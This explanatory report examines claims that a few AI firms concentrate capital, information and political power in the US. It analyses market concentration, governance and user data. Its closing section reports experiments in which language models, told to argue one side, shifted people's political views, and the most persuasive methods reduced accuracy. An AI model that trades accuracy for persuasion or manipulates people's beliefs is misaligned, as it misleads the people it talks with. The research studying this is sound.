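# Concentration of capital, information and political power in a few AI firms, and the concern about it in both US parties

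## What the claim says

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems or own the chips and data centers they run on. In the United States, researchers, campaigners and politicians from both major parties worry that these companies are gaining too much economic and political power. In a 2026 study, 272 AI experts ranked "power centralization", a closely related category, among the most severe risks from AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote in June 2026 that a handful of companies were assembling "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent in the American experience".

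Senator Josh Hawley's sentence about the companies comes from *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, an essay he published on 10 June in First Things, a magazine about religion and public life. Much of the essay repeats a speech he had given days earlier at a Washington gala hosted by American Compass, a populist conservative think tank with ties to Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The sentence is not in the extracts from the speech that his office released in *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026).

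Hawley frames the issue in religious terms. He goes back to the Puritans who sailed to Massachusetts in 1630 and borrows their leader John Winthrop's distinction between liberty, the freedom to do what is good and just, and license, the freedom of the strong to take what they can. He argues that AI is a tool that could serve either, but that it will put more power into fewer hands unless citizens make deliberate choices. After the sentence about the companies, he describes the country as a letter K, with investors, engineers and founders rising along the upper arm while truck drivers, paralegals and recent graduates sink along the lower one. He then turns to jobs, data centers and the harm chatbots can do to children. He waits until near the end to ask "Who decides?", the question he thinks lies behind all of these.

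Hawley asserts the claim more than he argues for it. He gives figures on jobs and electricity, but none on how much capital the companies hold, and no evidence about their control of information. On political power, he mostly describes elites who share boards, conferences and neighborhoods. He comes closer to evidence in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), an op-ed published the same week in The Free Press, a news and opinion site. There he points to the GUARD Act, his bill to punish companies whose AI products sexually solicit children or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0, and he takes the pressure against a full Senate vote as a sign of which companies hold power. He may be right, though bills stall in the Senate for many reasons. He also describes Festus, Missouri, where the city council approved a $6 billion data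 center despite the doubts of hundreds of residents, and voters soon removed every council member who was up for re-election. Hawley presents this as proof that citizens can still decide, which counts against the claim.

### Which companies critics mean

Hawley never lists the handful of firms. He names Meta and OpenAI's ChatGPT, both in connection with children. The Economist's April 2026 article *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* gives the usual list of five, all of which build AI models: Sam Altman's OpenAI, Dario Amodei's Anthropic, Google (where Demis Hassabis leads AI work), Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

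Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, gives a different list in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (Sanders, 2025): Musk, Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison and Jeff Bezos. Only Musk and Zuckerberg appear on both lists. The Economist picked the people who run the leading laboratories, while Sanders picked billionaires who are investing in AI. Ellison's company, Oracle, and Bezos's, Amazon, matter to AI largely because they own data centers that model builders rent. The term "AI firms" covers both model builders and data center owners, and some companies, such as Google, are both. Because a claim can be true of Google but false of Anthropic, it helps to name the firms each time.

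Some of the evidence for agreement between the parties is older than it appears. In July 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, a commentary that sets Hawley's sentence beside a quotation from Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. The commentary uses the present tense, "warns", to introduce her statement that the largest technology firms hold "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy", and gives no date for it. Warren published those words on 8 March 2019, while running for president, and Corbett (2019) reported them for Fortune that day in *Sen. Elizabeth Warren Wants to Break Up Big Tech*.

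Warren (2019), in *Here's How We Can Break Up Big Tech*, wrote about Amazon, Google and Facebook as platforms, meaning the marketplaces and search engines through which other businesses reach customers, and did not mention AI. She objected that these companies bought potential rivals, as Facebook did with Instagram and WhatsApp, and that they competed against the sellers who depended on them. Her main remedy would have forced any platform with at least $25 billion in annual revenue to separate from the businesses trading on it.

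The pairing shows that Warren, a leading Democrat, made a similar charge years before ChatGPT existed, against companies that have since become AI firms. It doesn't show what she thinks of OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Hawley also criticized the platforms before he turned to AI, and *Break Up Big Tech Behemoths to Reclaim American Freedom* (Hawley, 2025) targets Meta. Sanders's op-ed is better evidence of the concern on the left because it is about AI itself. He argues that investment in AI will multiply the wealth and power of people who already have a great deal of both.

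### Power, size and market share

An actor has power over a matter to the degree that it can get its way even when others object. Power is concentrated when few actors can get their way on matters that affect many people, with little to check them. Checks matter because a company that gets its way only until a court, a legislature or a rival stops it has less power than its size suggests.

People arguing about AI firms often confuse the size of a company, the concentration of a market and the concentration of power over public decisions. Each can occur without the others. Ford is a very large company, with well over 100,000 employees, but American drivers can buy from General Motors, Toyota or Hyundai instead, and Ford can lobby over fuel-economy rules without being able to write them. Market concentration is the degree to which a few sellers account for a market's sales or capacity, and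 it can be extreme even in a tiny market. The only pharmacy in a remote town has a local monopoly, but it has perhaps a dozen employees and no special influence over the town's taxes or schools.

The financial panic of 1907 may be the nearest American case of power over public decisions without a giant firm or a concentrated market. The country had no central bank, and according to The Economist, the banker J. P. Morgan personally acted as one. In effect, a private citizen decided which institutions would survive. Morgan's own partnership was small, and the United States had thousands of separate banks. The example is imperfect because some of his authority came from the huge railroad and steel companies he had put together.

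One kind of concentration can lead to another. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* describes how market power can turn into "rule-setting power" when a few companies control a technology that everyone else relies on. By this account, dominant firms in earlier industrial eras had great economic influence, but public bodies largely kept authority over competition policy, labor standards and financial regulation. Market power does not necessarily become political power. A high market share is a reason to look for political power, but anyone who claims to have found it still has to show how the company turned its market power into political power.

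### How companies build AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its makers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They train it to predict missing or upcoming pieces of huge amounts of text, computer code and images. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Further training, using tasks whose results a computer can check and people's ratings of the model's answers, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

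The work takes compute, data and skilled staff. Compute is the processing power used to train AI models and then to run them each time someone asks a question. It comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. The data come from the public web, material licensed from publishers and other owners, and people's use of the companies' own products. The Economist observes that a laboratory needs a few clever people and a lot of computing power, so the companies that shape AI employ far fewer workers than the industrial giants of the past did.

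The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* that from about 2012 researchers could get large gains in performance simply by using more compute and data. By its account, this made scale the field's working measure of progress, which benefited the big technology companies because they already held a disproportionate share of the computing resources, data, people and routes to revenue. Two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, still reached the frontier, but they did so on rented compute, which made them dependent on the companies that rent it to them.

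### How bills, super PACs and preemption work

The legislative process favors whoever wants no new law, because a bill's opponents need to win at only one stage. After a member of Congress introduces a bill, a committee considers it, and the chamber's leaders decide whether it gets a vote of all members. Both chambers must pass the same text. Then the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold up a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Bills not passed by the end of a two-year Congress lapse. The GUARD Act had cleared only its Senate committee when Hawley wrote in June. In November, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, he urged his party's senators to legislate while they still had a majority, which would last six more weeks according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's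 allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

Money enters politics through elections as well as lobbying. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two 2010 court rulings made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend without limit on their own political messages, and in *SpeechNow*, a federal appeals court allowed individuals to give without limit to committees that only spend on their own messages. In *AO 2010-11* (2010), the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, concluded from both rulings that corporations and labor unions could also give to these committees without limit.

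AI investors and executives have their own super PACs, including Leading the Future. The formal ban on coordination is broad and, according to the FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, covers spending in cooperation with a candidate, a campaign or a party, or at their suggestion. Super PACs must also report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that when a donor is an organization, the public may not learn where its money originally came from.

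Federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and a federal agency can do so by rule where Congress has given it that authority. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but a president cannot preempt them by decree, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*. The order therefore asks Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress. According to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026), the draft is to replace conflicting state laws but leave some alone, including those on child safety.

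Congress has so far been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them (JD Supra, *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*). A draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). How preemption affects the balance of power depends on the national rules that Congress passes with it. Strict rules would move the decision from the states to Washington, while under weak ones a company that prevails once in Congress would no longer have to argue its case in fifty state capitals.

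### Five statements to test

Hawley's sentence packs several claims together, and evidence for one of them can easily pass as evidence for the rest. Taken apart, with the conclusion he draws from it, it comes to this:

1. Capital is concentrated in a few AI firms.
2. Information is concentrated in them.
3. Political power is concentrated in them.
4. The combination is unprecedented in the United States.
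5. The combination endangers self-government.

"Capital" could mean money or the chips and buildings that money buys, and the companies that have the most of one may not have the most of the other. "Information" is even vaguer, since it may refer to what the firms know about people, which was part of Warren's complaint in 2019, or to what people come to know and believe through the firms' products. Political power is the hardest to measure because most influence, unlike spending, isn't visible. A company can spend heavily on an election and see its preferred candidate lose, or get what it wants from an official who already agrees with it.

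The claim that this concentration is unprecedented is about capital, information and political power combined. A railroad baron with more capital, relative to the economy of his time, would be a counterexample only if he also had a comparable hold on information and politics. The Economist calls power of this kind in so few hands "hardly unprecedented". But it could still threaten self-government even if the country has faced it before.

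The sentence itself doesn't mention self-government, but Hawley raises it later in the essay, where he writes that a country governed by oligarchs "is not a republic", and more directly in the op-ed, where he calls AI "a question of self-government". The firms' wealth alone doesn't establish a threat to self-government. They must also be able to get their way on public questions against the wishes of voters and their representatives, or have a plausible path to gaining that power.

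## Capital: who owns the chips, the data centers and the models

Of the claims in Hawley's sentence, the one about capital is the easiest to check, because companies report much of what they sell and spend, and analysts estimate the rest. The answer varies across the industry, because a company can dominate one layer of the supply chain and face hundreds of rivals in the next. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review article that favors regulating the industry's structure, divides the supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a joke is using an application, which calls on a model. The model runs in a data center that a cloud company rents out, on chips that one company designed and another manufactured.

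### How to measure concentration

US antitrust law prohibits monopolization, collusion and mergers that lessen competition. Officials who enforce it usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400.

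Suppose five firms have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of a market. The index is then

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

If the two smallest firms, with shares of 15% and 10%, merge, the new firm has 25%. It contributes 625 points to the index, compared with 325 for the two separate firms, so the index rises by 300 to 2,550. A merger of firms with shares a and b adds 2ab points, here 2 × 15 × 10, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

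The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued their current merger guidelines together in 2023. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% of the market. The merging companies can try to rebut the presumption. The merger in the example meets the index test but not the market-share test, because the new firm has only 25%. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has kept the guidelines in force, and Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported that the agency was applying them to AI.

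These thresholds are conventions. The agencies raised them in 2010 and returned to the older, stricter ones in 2023, so a market at 2,250 would not have counted as highly concentrated in the years between. Under the current thresholds, any market with five or fewer firms is highly concentrated, because even five equal firms score 2,000. If Hawley's "handful" of companies really makes up a whole market, that market is highly concentrated, and the argument is about what the market includes. A high score isn't illegal in itself, since the presumption applies only to mergers.

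### Chips

Nvidia, an American company that began by designing graphics chips for video games, leads the AI chip market by a wide margin, though estimates of its share vary. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates of around 80% of high-end data center chips. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives about 90% of AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy calculation for AI. *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power.

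These figures probably differ because they count different things. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and until recently it used them itself or rented out access rather than selling them. TPUs therefore add to the world's computing power but hardly appear in a count of chip sales. Nvidia's share alone contributes 3,600 points to the HHI on the lowest estimate and 8,100 on the highest, so the market's HHI is at least twice the threshold for "highly concentrated" whichever estimate is used.

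A high-end Nvidia chip sells for about $30,000, and according to 虎嗅网 the company's profit margin has reached 75%, some 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Such margins attract rivals, and around 150 companies are now developing AI chips. AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics chips, more than doubled its quarterly data center revenue to $6.7 billion, but Nvidia's was $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. Part of the gap comes from software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a toolkit of ready-made code that works only with Nvidia hardware. Koh explains that a firm that has built its products on CUDA finds it a hassle to switch, even to a cheaper or faster chip.

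The stronger challenge to Nvidia comes from its largest customers. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest networks of data centers, bought $60.1 billion of that quarter's $107.6 billion. They are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, and Google and Amazon have begun selling theirs to outsiders. The remaining $47.5 billion came from AI laboratories and "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Tunguz describes these customers as safer for Nvidia because they build no competing chips, though they need its help with financing. Nvidia has tightened its financing terms, and these customers' share of its sales slipped from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter, a change too small to show much. However, OpenAI, one of the laboratories, is developing a chip with the American chip designer Broadcom.

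TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips. When *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* appeared, only Samsung could make anything similar. Both companies needed machines from ASML, a Dutch firm that was the world's only supplier of the equipment for printing the smallest circuits and charged up to $200 million per machine. The steps in the supply chain with the fewest suppliers are therefore controlled by companies based outside the United States, and neither Hawley nor Sanders names them.

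### Cloud and data centers

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports market shares for the third quarter of 2026 from Synergy Research Group, a firm that tracks cloud spending. Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX (which bought Musk's xAI earlier in the year) had 3%, and Anthropic and the neocloud CoreWeave had 2% each. By these figures, the five largest firms contribute 1,325 points to the HHI and all others add about 30, which makes the market moderately concentrated. A year earlier, the five largest contributed 1,435.

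The three leaders' combined market share has barely changed. It was 61% in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% in the same quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and it was back at 61% in 2026. Over those three years, quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $168 billion. The law-review article describes cloud computing as "highly concentrated", which is fair in the ordinary sense because three firms make most of the sales, but the market doesn't fall into the merger guidelines' category of that name. The figures cover all cloud computing, including ordinary websites and company databases, so the market for renting AI chips alone could be more or less concentrated.

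Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To compare different chips, it uses their peak speeds to convert them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model from 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Google's own TPU chips supply about three-quarters of that, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

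These numbers allow a rough estimate of the HHI. Google's 25% share adds 625 points. Meta, with about 2.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, adds about 130. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold roughly 35%. The total would be about 1,150 if those three had equal shares, and about 1,470 if their shares were as uneven as possible with Google still the largest owner. The other owners are much smaller (xAI had about 3%) and would add little. Five companies therefore own most of the world's AI compute, but ownership is only moderately concentrated on the scale that the antitrust agencies use.

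The five companies' share of chip ownership rose while the top three's share of cloud sales stayed level. The two measures can differ because Meta buys huge numbers of chips but has no cloud business, so its purchases count only toward ownership. The ownership data are also less exact than the sales data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal or financial criteria. Outside investors may own part of a data center that the estimates credit to a technology company, and the figures for China leave out smuggled chips.

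### Models and applications

Owning chips and using them are different things. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, while Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, since the same chips also choose advertisements, rank posts and, at Google, serve cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading laboratories was using at the end of 2025:

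| Laboratory | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The shares are close to those in the worked example, so the HHI is almost the same, at about 2,220. If these five laboratories make up the market for frontier models, that market is highly concentrated, and a merger between any two of them would add more than 300 points to the HHI.

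But the five used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest went to smaller developers of language models, to people running open-weight models (whose makers publish the trained parameters, so that others can run and alter them) and to AI for video, biology, robotics and recommendations. If the market includes all of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were in operation, the five laboratories contribute only about 325 points, more than four-fifths less than under the narrower definition. The right definition depends on whether customers unhappy with the best models would accept weaker ones. A company that needs an agent to rewrite a large body of software may not, while one that wants to sort its email probably would.

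Compute is a proxy for sales, and sales figures for the laboratories are patchy. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Growth like this could bring consolidation. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's AI compute, and that their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. To keep quadrupling, they would need spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

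Applications are the layer with the most firms and the worst data. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and in October Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures can't be converted into market shares, because they cover different periods and many people use both products. There are also thousands of smaller products. A start-up can build one without training a model if it pays a laboratory for each question its software sends to the laboratory's model. The start-up then depends on the laboratory, even if the two compete. For example, a company that sells a writing assistant built on OpenAI's model also competes with ChatGPT.

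### What the largest companies are spending

For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together, that is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

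Epoch AI estimated in May that worldwide capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, nearly 1% of world economic output. Four companies must account for a large part of it, even after excluding what they spend on warehouses.

By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had also committed over $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That sum isn't comparable with the annual figures because it includes energy contracts and leases that run for as long as 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. The long leases would make it hard for these companies to change course, since they would owe rent on the buildings even if demand disappoints.

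### Why the costs favor a few firms

AI labs have economies of scale, as railroads did, because the up-front cost of research and training is the same whether a model serves a thousand people or a billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of its compute went to research and training. Spread over roughly a billion users, that half comes to about $8 each. A rival that did the same research and training for 10 million users would have to recover about $800 from each.

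Spending on AI computing has grown quickly, and few investors can finance a new company at the current scale. Meta used about $25 million worth of Nvidia chips to train one of its models in 2023, according to the law-review article. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power rose even more, about seventeenfold, because chips also improved.

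*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* goes further and finds features of a natural monopoly in machine learning. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could, as with the water pipes under a street. The comparison has some force for training, since five laboratories that each train a similar model are duplicating expensive work. It fits less well for answering users' questions, which takes the other half of OpenAI's compute, because that cost rises with every user, as it would for a smaller company. Five frontier laboratories have also kept raising money for several years, which would be hard to explain in a strict natural monopoly. High fixed costs seem to limit the market to a few firms without reducing it to one.

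AI firms spend much of their research money on experiments that come before the final training run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments. A competitor that learns which experiments succeeded can skip many of the failures, so catching up may be much cheaper than leading.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Money also flows between the layers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Part of the two companies' investment would therefore return to them as revenue. Critics call such deals circular financing. The deals make demand for chips look stronger than it is if the laboratory can pay only with its suppliers' money. If revenue from the laboratory's own customers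 covers the bill, the deal is more like a car maker lending people the money to buy its cars. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 makes it more plausible that its customers will cover the bill, although that growth does not show that the company is profitable.

The AI Now Institute was more pessimistic in 2025, writing that the laboratories lost money on every user and had no profitable uses in sight. It cited OpenAI's $5 billion loss and the $5.6 billion in cash that Anthropic had burned through. It also argued that the cloud companies gain from the data center boom even if AI disappoints, because laboratories rent from them in the meantime. The first argument has proved a poor forecast of demand. The second is a better guide to who bears the risk, though a cloud company that has borrowed to build for a laboratory will also suffer if the laboratory can't pay.

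These investments also connect companies that look like competitors. Google has a stake in Anthropic, rents it chips and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon is another major investor, and its Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025. An HHI that treats Google and Anthropic as fully separate firms understates concentration if Google can influence Anthropic or has less reason to undercut it. An investor's influence varies with the terms of its stake. In March 2025 The New York Times reported from court records that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no board seat.

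Companies depend less on a supplier when they have several to choose from, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding suppliers. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft and now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. It has also renegotiated its terms with Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Anthropic agreed to rent from a direct rival, xAI, taking all of its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Musk's company had chips to spare and Anthropic was short of them, so the deal helped a competitor grow, though it can also be read as a sign of a tight circle of companies that all do business with each other.

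### Who controls the firms

Hawley and Sanders are at least as worried about the people in charge of AI companies as about the companies themselves. In an ordinary public company each share carries one vote, so whoever puts up most of the capital can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Several AI firms are set up so that providing most of the capital does not bring this control.

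Meta has two classes of stock. The shares sold to the public carry one vote each, while those in the second class, nearly all owned by Mark Zuckerberg, carry ten. This gives Zuckerberg a majority of the votes with well under a fifth of the shares, so the other shareholders could not remove him even if they all agreed. Alphabet has a similar arrangement, which gives its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about half of the votes. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia give every share one vote, and none of them has a majority owner.

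Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 with a share structure that gives outside shareholders almost no control, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders' holding company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though amendments could change it.

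Such a structure is meant to let the company refuse a profitable course that it thinks is dangerous, without fear that investors will replace the board. It also prevents investors from stepping in if the founders and trustees are the ones making the mistake. The structure matters to the claim about concentration because it separates control from wealth. The founders could give away most of their fortunes and keep the same control over the company, so a measure of who owns the capital would show their power shrinking when it hadn't changed.

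OpenAI also separates ownership from control. After it restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the business and the right to appoint its directors, while Microsoft held a larger stake of about 27%. At several of the leading laboratories, a very small group makes the final decisions, and in most cases that group is smaller than the number of investors.

### How hard the firms compete

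None of this has given any one firm a lasting lead. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Three weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis also found, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, that Neon scored in line with Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

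Open-weight models further limit what the leaders can charge. The best of them, which are Chinese, trail the leading closed models by some months, and Epoch AI thinks demand for them may be surging. A laboratory that raised its prices sharply would lose the customers who can make do with a slightly older level of quality. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* expresses doubt that open models can solve the larger problem of concentration, because whoever runs one still needs chips and a data center. Price trends support this doubt. The cost of completing a given task with a model has been falling, but the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Competition among laboratories lowers prices for their customers, but it also raises their suppliers' earnings because the laboratories are bidding for the same scarce chips.

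The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their businesses bring in less cash than they spend once capital spending is counted. These deficits are consistent with either strong competition or growing concentration. A monopolist with nothing to fear would have little reason to run them, but companies also spend heavily when they expect the survivors to own a very profitable market. A rival without an advertising business to draw on can't run such deficits for long, so the outcome depends on whether the smaller firms can keep up.

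Some newcomers are gaining ground in cloud computing. Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon has lost three percentage points of the market in a year, although Google, an established company, gained the same amount. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the new entrants will struggle to make a profit over the coming years, and that "there will be consolidation".

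## Information: what the firms know and what the public hears through them

Nobody totals information the way Synergy totals cloud sales, so Hawley's sentence can't be tested until the meanings of "information" are separated. The word can mean data about people, influence over what they believe, or what the firms know about their own models that outsiders can't check. A firm can have one of these without the others. It could store a billion people's conversations without changing any votes, and a firm with few customers could still be the only one that knows what its newest model can do.

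### The size of the audience

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI later announced that its models had passed 1 billion active users, according to CTV News. By September the figure was 1.2 billion a week.

When ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI also reported that people spent four times as long in it as in all other AI apps combined. If so, ChatGPT had 80% of the time and would contribute 6,400 points to an HHI of time spent, more than three times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The figure deserves some suspicion because OpenAI was reporting its own success. OpenAI also said people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest app, and both claims can be true only if that app accounts for nearly all the remaining time.

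About 10% of Americans say they get news from chatbots, while 60% say they read AI-generated summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation. Google may therefore reach more Americans with AI-written text through its search page than through its Gemini chatbot.

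### What the firms learn about their users

People often tell an AI assistant much more than the few words they type into a search engine, such as by sharing a draft resignation letter along with their reasons for resigning. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, which carries details from one conversation to the next, and Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI have since added similar features. According to *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), these features can store a user's name, job, location, preferences, earlier chats and files from their computer. Metaxa and Engler expect the companies to gather more of this information over time and to use it in advertising, among other things. OpenAI has an obvious reason to do so, since its advertising pilot reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks.

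How much a company may keep depends on its terms and the user's settings, and the defaults tend to protect employers better than people using AI at home. OpenAI's terms let it train on ordinary ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out, but it does not train on business customers' data by default. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to ask users whether it may train on their chats. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, instead of 30 days.

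A company can also learn about the public as a whole. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic used an internal tool to sort 250,000 conversations from one week in September by subject. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Anthropic published only totals, but the exercise shows that an AI company can find out within days what many people want to know before an election, and that nobody outside the company can repeat the count.

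Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that holding all this data gives a company power. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero and the people who produce it earn little. Most of the value goes to whoever can gather and process it on a large scale. Vincent and colleagues therefore want the producers to bargain collectively. But cheap copying also hurts the AI firms. The paper notes that laboratories try to train on the output of leading models, so some of what a leader has learned from its data leaks to its rivals.

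### Persuasion when people agree to talk politics

A company could also use what it knows about people to change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive chatbots are in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model and then rated it again. The researchers had told the model to argue for one side of an issue from a list of 707. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

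The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the frontier models of early 2025 moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. Talking with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

Personal data did little to make the models more persuasive. Giving the model a participant's views, or training it on data that also included age, party and other details, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Telling it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

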